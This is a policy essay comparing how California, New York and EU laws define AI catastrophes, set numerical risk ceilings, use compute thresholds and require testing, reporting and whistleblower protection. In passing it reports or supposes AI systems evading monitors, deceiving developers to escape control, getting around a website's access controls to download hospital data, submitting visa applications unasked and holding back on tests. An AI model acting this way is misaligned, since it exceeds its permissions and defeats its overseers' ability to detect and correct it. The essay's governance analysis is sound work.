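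Some regulators set lower probabilities for larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear regulator's limit for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people is a yearly chance of 10^−5 / *N²*, which works out as follows:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly chance | Expected deaths a year at that chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

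A regulator who cared only about expected deaths would set limits that kept the last column constant. Under the Dutch limit, it falls by a factor of ten at each step, so one accident with 1,000 deaths is treated as much worse than 100 accidents with 10 deaths each. If we extended the formula to 1 million deaths, the limit would be one in a million billion per year. No AI developer could demonstrate that its system's risk was that low.

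Other countries and industries set different limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that a British standard for transporting dangerous substances allows a yearly chance of one in a million, while a Swiss standard for tunnels and fixed installations allows only one in 100 billion. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few calculated them from costs and benefits. An AI regulator therefore can't look up the right limit and would have to justify the one she chose.

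### Why an AI ceiling has to cover the industry

Suppose a regulator allows each of ten AI developers a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.9999^10, or about 1 in 1,000. Over twenty years it is 1 − 0.9999^200, or about 2%. With thirty developers, all obeying the rule, the twenty-year chance would be nearly 6%.

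Risk adds up across reactors in the same way. If a hundred reactors were exactly at the NRC's benchmark, there would be about a 1% chance each year that at least one would suffer core damage. That risk is easier to accept because another barrier usually stands between a damaged core and the public, whereas a ceiling on AI catastrophe limits the probability of the disaster itself.

The risks may not be independent. If all ten developers relied on the same flawed safety method, they might all fail in the same year, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be closer to 1 in 10,000. Such links can't raise that chance above 1 in 1,000, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

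But that sum covers only disasters the regulator has counted against some developer. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, points out that an attacker could combine several models that are each safe alone. One model might find a flaw in a power company's software, and another might write the messages that trick its staff. If each developer assesses only its own model, the sum leaves out this attack.

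A regulator who wants the yearly chance of any AI catastrophe to stay below 1 in 10,000 must cap the whole industry's risk and divide the allowance among developers. Ten developers with equal shares would each get 1 in 100,000, and an eleventh would need part of the others' shares. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that a company similarly divide a risk "budget" among its models' abilities. A developer that wanted a model to be especially good at coding, for example, might allot more of the budget to cyberattacks and less to other risks. Dividing a budget between rival companies would be harder, since each would lobby for a larger share.

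The period a limit covers also matters. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, has suggested capping existential risk at, for example, 1% per company per month, as judged by independent assessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the formula for adding up such risks. If the monthly hazard is *h*, the chance of catastrophe within *m* months is 1 − *e^(−hm)*. One company at the cap would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, and ten would have a 70% chance between them. These risks seem extraordinarily high to permit, but a single leading company held to the cap would be far safer than full-speed development, which in the group's own example has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe over 18 months.

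A company can also meet a monthly cap by going slowly, without making anyone safer. Gan distinguishes the risk of having a powerful model in use, which grows with time, from the risk of taking the next step in capability. If a step carries a 6% risk at any speed, a company could spread it over six months to stay within a 1% monthly cap, but the total risk would still be 6%.

### Who could set it

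Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to set the ceiling, because a company that set its own would decide how much danger to impose on other people. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* likewise calls for academia and civil society to take part.

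A national regulator with full public support would still control only part of the total risk. If four of the ten developers are abroad, she can keep the world's risk below the ceiling only by making domestic companies offset the risk from foreign ones, or by agreeing on shares with other governments. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposes that companies assess the risk of major harm before releasing certain powerful systems. The authorities in every country where people could use a system would have to approve the company's assessment that this risk is below an authorised level. This would give a government some power over imported models, but not over a dangerous model that a foreign developer kept for its own use.

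### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A ceiling becomes useful to a developer when it applies to a particular decision, such as whether to release a model. Koessler and colleagues call this a risk threshold. For example, it might rule out any release that raises the chance of cybercriminals causing a set amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is the level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, at which a developer must add safeguards.

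Developers mostly use capability thresholds because it is easier to test what a model can do than to estimate how much harm will result. The harm also depends on how many people want to attack, how skilled they are and how well their targets defend themselves.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies on how well they define the risk they will tolerate. Almost all scored below 10%, and the best, Meta, scored 22%. None expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. xAI came closest to quantifying its tolerance for misuse, citing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, but it did not state an acceptable probability for such a disaster.

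A capability threshold that isn't based on a probability of harm could allow almost any amount of risk. Suppose 50 people a year would try to use a model to carry out a biological attack. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success alone and a 1 in 1,000 chance with the model's help. Without safeguards, the model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by about 4.4 percentage points. To keep the increase below 0.1 points, the safeguards must stop about 98% of these people from getting help. The developer could then set a capability threshold under which a model that makes a novice ten times as likely to succeed is released only with safeguards that stop 98% of attempts to misuse it.

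If 500 people would try, however, the same safeguards would let through ten times as much risk, and the developer would need to stop about 99.8% of them. So a capability threshold that looks purely technical can depend on a guess about how many terrorists there are.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company or regulator first choose the tolerable level of risk, then trace the ways a model could cause harm, and use the result to set capability thresholds, which would guide most day-to-day decisions. Using the same unit for every danger would make it easier to notice if a company was strict about pathogens and lax about hacking. Choosing the number in advance would also make it harder for executives who had spent heavily on a model to decide that whatever risk it carried was acceptable. Because the risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues don't want decisions to follow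 from them automatically. Crossing a risk threshold might instead require the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

Anyone using a risk threshold must also choose a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. If each developer compares its new model with rivals' models already on sale, five releases in a row could each add 0.09 points, staying within a limit of 0.1 but adding 0.45 in total. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. Measuring every release from the same fixed starting point would prevent this accumulation, but rivals' releases would then use up the allowance before some developer could release its own model.

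### Whether a developer could show that it complies

The most serious objection to a numerical limit is that no AI developer can yet show that it meets one. A clean record proves very little, because we would need about 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years with ten developers, to be 95% confident that a developer's yearly chance of causing one is below 1 in 10,000.

The nuclear industry couldn't wait that long either, so it relies on probabilistic risk assessment, which NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* describes as a structured look at how likely serious failures are and what they would lead to. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years, and all its backup generators fail to start one time in 1,000. If core damage followed whenever both happened together, it would occur about once every 20,000 years. Engineers can estimate the generators' failure rate by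 starting them thousands of times, and a generator performs the same whether or not an inspector is watching.

AI developers can measure some steps towards a disaster too, such as how often a model breaks into a test network or how often its safeguards fail. But these measurements are hard to combine. If three monitoring programs each miss 1 in 100 dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 1 in a million. But a model that had learned to recognise monitoring might get past all three in the same way, and the true figure could be 1 in 100. Kasirzadeh adds that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, depends on their skill and creativity, and that real users may make requests unlike any the testers tried.

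Companies would also have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, so that one person estimates how much a model helps someone acquire a pathogen and another estimates how much it helps with releasing it. Assessors who see only part of the estimate would find it harder to steer the total towards a convenient answer. This would reduce deliberate bias, but all the assessors could still be wrong.

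The regulator would also need to know how quickly safety research can reduce the risk. Gan works through a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Without new safety research, the risk from the most advanced model in the scenario would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If the developer put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take about 17 months. A rival might catch up if development took more than 30 months. If safety research were half as productive, the halvings would take about 34 months, and the government would have to abandon either the ceiling or the 30-month deadline.

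The effect of a limit also depends on who bears the burden of proof. A limit of 1 in 10,000 amounts to a ban if developers must prove that they comply, but it will rarely stop anyone if the regulator has to prove a violation. An official who trusted the Delphi experts would think the industry was already far over the limit. Their five-year estimate for dangerous capabilities, even with pragmatic efforts, is 12%. That is about 2.5% a year, or 25 times the combined limit for ten developers at 1 in 10,000 each.

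The objection is strong enough to rule out using a small numerical limit as a pass-or-fail test for releasing models, at least for now. It is much weaker if officials use the limit as the NRC uses its safety goals, to decide how strict their other rules should be. Testers can at least try to check whether safeguards stop 98% of attempts at misuse, and the limit gives officials a reason to ask for 98% instead of 80%.

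### Sorting risks by urgency and consequence

Regulators can also treat present harms and catastrophes separately without using probabilities at all. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Chinese and foreign experts produced in November, sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. A risk is more urgent if it is already causing harm, spreads quickly or leaves little time to intervene. Its consequences are greater if the harm would reach more people, last longer or be harder to reverse. Each combination calls for a different response:

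| | Local and easier to correct | Widespread or hard to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More urgent | Rapid response to stop the harm spreading | Tests and safeguards before release, with a way to intervene afterwards |
| Less urgent | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

Voice-cloning fraud is urgent because it is already happening and criminals can copy a successful scam within hours. Since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns that used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials and get access to accounts or money. Each scam does limited damage, so it calls for a rapid response. A bank that spots a new scam would report it, platforms would block similar messages, potential victims would get a warning, and people who had lost money would get help recovering it.

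Losing control of a highly autonomous AI system would have much wider and possibly irreversible consequences. The risk is also urgent if there might be only hours to intervene. In that case, the developer should test the model for dangerous abilities before release, delay the release if the results are bad, and keep the ability to take over from the model, return to an earlier version or shut it down.

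It is less obvious that loss of control is urgent. The World Internet Conference's experts acknowledge that its likelihood and triggers are uncertain, and that most of the evidence comes from tests and expert opinion. Someone who expects years of clear warning signs could put it under long-term monitoring instead, and the experts offer no numerical cut-offs to settle this. Neither scale includes probability, so a far-fetched disaster that would unfold quickly gets the same treatment as a likely one.

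The scheme also doesn't determine how an agency should divide its staff between a fraud hotline and a laboratory for testing models. A risk ceiling could do this by giving the laboratory whatever it needed to keep the risk below the ceiling and leaving the hotline to compete with other programmes for the rest. But if officials thought the laboratory needed the whole budget, fraud victims would get nothing, even if helping them cost very little.

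## How laws define a catastrophe and whom they cover

Before a regulator can cap the probability of a catastrophe, legislators have to define "catastrophe" and decide which companies to cover. In most laws on frontier models, the size of a model or its developer determines which developers have duties, and the definition of catastrophe determines which dangers they must look for.

### The legal texts

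SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, aimed to prevent "critical harm", according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). SB 53 replaced that term with "catastrophic risk". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same definition. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's AI Act refers instead to "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines much more broadly.

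| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act (in force) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, for some kinds of harm, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same as SB 53 | No number; a "significant impact" on the EU market |
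| Pathways | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited human oversight; other harms as grave | Expert-level help with the same weapons; cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Same as SB 53 | None in the definition; a voluntary code names four |
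| Link between model and harm | The model "caused or materially enabled" it | The developer's work on the model, or use of it, will "materially contribute" to it | Same as SB 53 | The risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread at scale |
| Size of model | Over 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million; also some large modifications of such models | Over 10^26 operations | Same as SB 53 | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others |
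| Size of developer | No test | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the main duties | Same as SB 53 | No test |

The American thresholds are far below the 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses that counted as catastrophic in the Delphi survey. SB 1047 left "mass casualties" undefined, so a developer couldn't have known whether an attack that killed 20 people qualified. SB 53 sets a number, but all the harm must come from one incident. Because of SB 53's revenue test, a well-funded start-up with no sales could train a model as powerful as any rival's and still avoid most of the law's duties, whereas SB 1047 would have covered it fully.

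The link a law requires between a model and a harm matters most when a disaster is unlikely. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer could have argued that a terrorist attack using its model was possible but not probable. California and New York now require only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A 1% chance of an attack that would kill thousands could meet that test.

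All three American texts exclude harm from information that people could find elsewhere, but they differ on which sources count. Suppose a frontier model explains how to make a nerve agent, and a small free model already gives much the same explanation. SB 1047 would have let the frontier model's developer point to the small model as an alternative source, but SB 53 does not, because the source cannot be a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data.

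The EU definition covers harm to people's health, safety and basic rights, to public security, and to society as a whole. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which requires them always to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When they look for further risks, they must also draw on a longer list that includes discrimination and loss of privacy. European law therefore separates catastrophe from present harm less sharply than California's does.

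### An attack, a wave of fraud and an escape

The table shows how these differences affect particular cases. "Covered" means that a large developer would have to consider the danger in advance, not that anyone would have to pay for the harm afterwards.

| Case | SB 1047 | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model helps one attacker do $2 billion of damage | Covered in most versions | Depends on the weapon and on who is in charge | Covered |
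| A model worsens many small frauds that cost $2 billion in total | Covered only if the model commits them with little oversight | Not covered, unless they count as one incident | Arguable |
| An unreleased model escapes its developer's control | Covered | Covered if the escape could lead to a large enough disaster | Depends on where and how the developer was using it |

Suppose an attacker follows a model's expert advice to build a radioactive "dirty bomb". The bomb kills nobody but contaminates a business district, which costs $2 billion to clean and rebuild. SB 53 covers this attack because the property damage alone exceeds the law's $1 billion threshold. SB 1047 required mass casualties for attacks with such weapons, so it could have covered this attack only through its clause on other harms of comparable severity.

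An attacker might instead hack a power company, asking the model for help at each step and deciding what to do next. SB 1047 explicitly included models that give "precise instructions" for attacking critical infrastructure. SB 53 includes a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and this attacker is supervising closely. A $2 billion attack could therefore fall outside California's definition of catastrophe because a person directed it. This gap matters less as models improve, since the developer of a model that can complete a whole attack alone has to consider the risk that someone will let it do so. The European code covers attacks whether a person directs them or the model acts alone, because it includes making attacks easier for people who couldn't otherwise carry them out.

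For the second case, suppose swindlers use a model to write more convincing messages, and 400,000 victims lose an extra $5,000 each. The total is $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near SB 53's threshold, and people are running the frauds. SB 53 might apply if one model ran the whole campaign unsupervised, because the law lists theft by false pretence and doesn't define "incident". SB 1047 had no single-incident rule, so officials could have added up the damage from frauds that a model committed with limited oversight.

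Under the EU act, the difficult question is whether the fraud risk is specific to the most advanced models. The code's description of harmful manipulation includes deceiving large populations. But if older, cheaper models write scam messages nearly as well, a developer can argue that its frontier model adds little to the risk. Ordinary fraud laws apply either way.

The third case is the hardest, because many product rules apply only once a company sells something. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that unreleased models may be riskier than released ones because companies often use internal versions that comply with any request, and may let them change the company's code or start training runs.

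SB 53 clearly applies to unreleased models, because it covers risks from developing, storing and using a model. One of its three pathways to catastrophe is a model evading its developer's control, but this counts only if the escape could cause a disaster above the law's threshold. The developer has to report an escape that injures nobody only if the model deceived the developer to get past its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047's list of safety incidents included any "escape of the model weights" that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, with or without deception.

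SB 53's narrower reporting rule could leave out useful warnings. An OpenAI model got around a government website's access controls to download hospital data. SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report of an incident like that, because it injured nobody and the controls belonged to the website, not to OpenAI.

Kwon and Casper also point out that both state laws require large developers to review the risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, without defining how much use counts as extensive. New York's act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. An unreleased model that a company keeps in California could escape without the act ever applying to it.

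European law is less clear, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out arguments on both sides. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a model that escapes during testing is arguably outside it. But the act also applies when a company puts an AI system into service for its "own use in the Union". Kwon and Casper think this provision would cover most models used for real work inside a company. That argument would be much weaker if an American company used the model only in the United States.

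### Catastrophes that build up slowly

The fraud case raises the broader problem that a great deal of harm can build up without any single disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when an AI system far more capable than people seizes control. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar in that no single emission does much damage.

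Kasirzadeh describes the process in stages. A disturbance first spreads through connected systems, such as from one automated trader to the rest of a market. Disturbances then amplify one another until the whole system crosses a tipping point. In the paper's imagined world of 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and documents have made it hard to establish basic facts, governments watch their citizens closely, and networks of hacked household devices attack power grids. People might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave society poorly prepared for the next emergency.

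A law with a single-incident threshold would miss most of this. Fifty cyberattacks that each did $200 million of damage would cause $10 billion in total, yet none would count as catastrophic under SB 53. The final shock might also have nothing to do with AI. If a storm brought down a power grid that years of cyberattacks had weakened, it would be hard to show that any particular frontier model had materially contributed to the blackout. Many of the earlier harms might have come from programs too small for SB 53 to cover.

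How much harm accumulates depends on how quickly people repair it. Suppose AI incidents do $5 billion of damage every year. If society repairs half of all outstanding damage each year, the total never exceeds $10 billion, but if it repairs only a tenth, the total climbs towards $50 billion. Kasirzadeh's scenario is worrying because some of the harms, such as distrust and unemployment, would slow repair.

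The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how a slow collapse might happen but not how likely one is. Kasirzadeh also doesn't say where the tipping points are, which is what a legislator would most need to know. Deleting "single incident" from SB 53 wouldn't solve the problem, because almost any product with a billion users will eventually contribute to 50 serious injuries. A definition that included all such products would no longer pick out catastrophes.

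A better response is to keep the threshold for sudden disasters and rely on laws about fraud, surveillance and employment to slow the accumulation of harms. On this view, those laws also reduce existential risk. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were different from his own about extinction, and that he didn't consider hers "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms Gebru studies could be early stages of the collapse Hinton fears. The European code covers this possibility to a small extent, because the features it associates with systemic risk include the potential for one harm to set off others.

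### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The bill was much stricter than SB 53. For example, it would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that California should leave regulation to Washington. He objected to the bill mainly because it selected models by their cost and computing power instead of their actual risks. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", because a smaller, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one, or more so.

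Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or worked in a high-risk setting. He said it would hold a large model to strict standards even for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

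Some supporters doubted that these were Newsom's real reasons. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi did not believe at all that Newsom thought the bill wasn't comprehensive enough, and noted that he had faced heavy lobbying. Even if they are right about his motives, that doesn't show his argument is wrong.

A stronger reply is that nobody can list in advance the high-risk uses of the models the bill was meant for. Analysts for the California State Assembly wrote that it addressed models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". A rule based on use would also miss a terrorist who asks about pathogens at home, on the same chatbot that other people use to plan holidays. The developer is the only party a regulator can realistically reach before such misuse happens.

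The complaint about basic functions is also weaker than it sounds, because the bill required a safety plan for each model, not for each customer use. The point about small models is better, but it supports adding them to the law, not exempting large ones.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also defines frontier models by computing power, regardless of how customers use them. It drops SB 1047's requirement that training cost more than $100 million. But its duties are much lighter, so covering a harmless model does less damage. Newsom's decision suggests that he could accept a size test when it triggered lighter duties. The legislature conceded part of his argument in the findings of SB 53. The text at AGORA states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that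 time".

### Whether computing power still identifies dangerous models

After the veto, Newsom's expert group examined the size test. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), lists the practical advantages of using training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. Companies have fairly well-established ways to measure it and can estimate it before they build the model, and outsiders who monitor data centres may be able to check the figure. Testing a model's abilities is more direct, but it can't be done until there is a model to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that a compute threshold applies even when a model poses dangers nobody has foreseen, which tests would miss.

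Even so, the expert group advised against using training compute alone. Compute predicts risk poorly, partly because it doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, and because different types of model need very different amounts of it. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer calculations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

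Some of the criticism applies less to current laws than to older proposals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, now matters less relative to reinforcement learning and inference compute. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already include the computing power used for this in their totals, along with any later fine-tuning by the developer. Neither law counts inference compute, which is the computing power a model uses when it answers a question.

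*Beyond Training* (September 2026) finds that every compute threshold it examines leaves out inference compute, the computation used to run a model after training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. The developer could then have the model work on each problem for a hundred times as long, or produce a thousand answers and keep the best. The model might outperform a larger rival that SB 53 covers. The European code treats a big increase in inference compute as a reason to test a model again, but only if the act already covers that model.

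A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. The small model may acquire much of the large one's ability while its own training stays below the threshold. Fine-tuning an existing model takes even less computing power, typically under 1% of what the original training used.

The experts who led the drafting of the European code's safety chapter worry that the EU's threshold is already too low, although these problems seem to call for a lower one. They wrote the chapter assuming that the rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years, most of them not among the most advanced. The European Commission's *Article 51*, updated to July 2026, still uses that figure. Companies can contest a model's classification by showing that its abilities don't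 create a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

The two sides disagree partly because they want the threshold for different purposes. A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models has to rise as companies spend more on training, while one meant to identify every model with a particular dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a virus, has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Suppose training a model with such an ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today and the requirement halves every year. In three years it would be 2.5 × 10^25, a quarter of California's threshold but still above Europe's, and in five years it would be about 6 × 10^24, below both.

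SB 53 follows the first approach. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year to keep the definition focused on the frontier. This makes the law reasonably good at finding the companies likely to reach a dangerous ability first, and tests of their models can warn officials what cheaper models may soon be able to do. The law is much worse at finding everyone who has the ability later. *Beyond Training* similarly treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen that can't govern what happens after training.

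The EU act partly remedies this by letting the Commission classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The criteria, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, include the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) and the quality or size of its training data. California's technology department has no such power over a small but dangerous model and can only recommend that the legislature change the definition.

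## Finding danger before release

Under current laws on AI catastrophe, the developers covered do most of the work of finding out whether their next model is dangerous before it hurts anyone. The laws require them to write down how they will look for danger, follow their own plans, and report some of what they find.

### Six steps to preventing a disaster

Suppose the danger is a chatbot that could guide a novice through making a virus. Preventing that takes roughly six steps:

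| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the dangerous outcome | Knowledge of how attacks happen | Abilities to test for, and the level at which to act | The real danger isn't on the list |
| Test for the ability | The model, and testers who try hard to get dangerous help from it | An estimate of what the model can do | The test is too easy, or the model holds back |
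| Add safeguards | The test results | Filters, monitoring and limits on who can use the model | A filter has a gap, or users get round it |
| Bring in outsiders | Access to the model, the data and the staff | A second opinion | The developer withholds evidence, or the outsiders need its goodwill |
| Report incidents | Someone noticing that something went wrong | A warning to officials | Nobody notices, or the law doesn't count the incident |
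| Protect employees who speak up | An employee's worry | Information that managers might have kept quiet | The law doesn't cover the employee, or she doesn't trust it |

The second and third steps each depend on the one before, because a developer can't test for a danger it never thought of or add safeguards against an ability it never found. The other three steps are meant to catch what the developer missed.

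How much outside testers catch depends on how much their tests differ from the developer's. If the developer's tests find 80% of a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards work against 90% of those, the developer prevents 72% of the dangers. If outside testers find half of what the developer missed, and the safeguards work equally well against those abilities, the share prevented rises to 81%. If the outsiders only repeat the developer's tests, it stays at 72%.

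Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its defences against chemical and biological misuse. The gap was in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Somebody had to go back and test the classifier to find the gap, because testing the model itself would not have revealed it.

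### One model under three laws

Imagine a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue that starts training a frontier model in February 2027. Its engineers begin using the model in June, and it goes on sale in California, New York and the EU on 1 September. The developer has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. These are its main duties:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
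| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Establish and publish one | Send it to the Commission's AI Office |
| Use inside the company | Send the state a summary of the risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Review the risks before extensive use | Assess risks during development; the law is unclear for models that never go on sale |
| Release | Publish a summary of the risk assessments and their results | Publish a transparency report | Send the AI Office a detailed report on the model |
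| Outside testing | Say how much there was | No audit required | Required by the code, with exceptions |
| Serious incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

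The European deadlines come first. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the EU's compute threshold. It may know this before training starts. The code then gives the developer four weeks to finalize its framework and expects it to test the model at set points during training.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer's framework to explain, among other things, how the developer decides that an ability is dangerous, what safeguards it would add, and how it keeps thieves from copying the model's weights. The law doesn't name a test that models must pass. The developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If it weakened a safeguard on 25 August, the public might not find out until 24 September, three weeks after the release.

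By June the company is using the model internally, and few people outside may know it exists. California's Office of Emergency Services will get a confidential summary of the risks of this use, but on a three-month schedule it might not arrive until September. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that anyone who watches only public releases misses this period, when a model may already be helping to build its successor.

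By 1 September, the developer must publish its transparency report for California. The report must state how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require any involvement. The developer can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. The EU's AI Office gets a fuller report than the public. The code also calls for independent evaluators to have tested the model, unless the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none, or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

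Suppose the developer discovers on 1 October that thieves have copied the model's weights and used them in an attack that injured someone. It would have to report to New York by 4 October, to the EU by 6 October and to California by 16 October. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's law.

If a model were stolen but nobody was injured, SB 53 wouldn't require a report, even though the thieves would still have the model. The European code would require one. Analysts for the California State Assembly record that legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Under the narrower rule, officials miss some useful warnings but avoid many trivial reports.

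The federal government has also begun to ask developers for reports. A State Department spokesman told Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The incident led to the first action by the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) reports that the task force told developers to report such incidents. If federal reporting rules become at least as strict as California's, the state can let developers follow the federal rules instead.

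### Duties to disclose and duties to be safe

Most duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act are duties to disclose. A developer that publishes honest reports can release a dangerous model without breaking either law, as long as its own framework allows the release. California's legislature acknowledged this limit in SB 53's findings, which state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

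SB 53 affects safety directly through one duty, which requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. But the duty restricts developers more if they promise more, which gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that could help a novice make a virus, and a rival promises only to "take the results into account". If both release equally dangerous models of this kind, only the first has broken the law.

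Publishing the frameworks creates pressure in the opposite direction, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare the two promises. The strength of that pressure depends on whether any of them read the frameworks, and a business choosing a chatbot may care much more about its price.

The EU act goes further and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the code, a developer should go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. That is a duty to be safe, although the developer first defines what counts as acceptable. The AI Office can challenge the developer's judgment, a power California's emergency office lacks.

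The penalties differ even more. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns in about 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company $600 million. SB 53's maximum was once $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysts, but that is still only about four hours of revenue. New York's figures come from Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement when she signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025. They are lower than in the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

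A small fine can still matter to a developer that cares about its reputation or breaks the law many times, but it won't matter much to one that expects to earn billions by releasing a model a month before its rivals.

### Employees who raise alarms

An employee may know that a test went badly long before any official does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, or to use contracts that would stop them from reporting. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but the law doesn't list newspapers.

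Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers see the concerns every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused.

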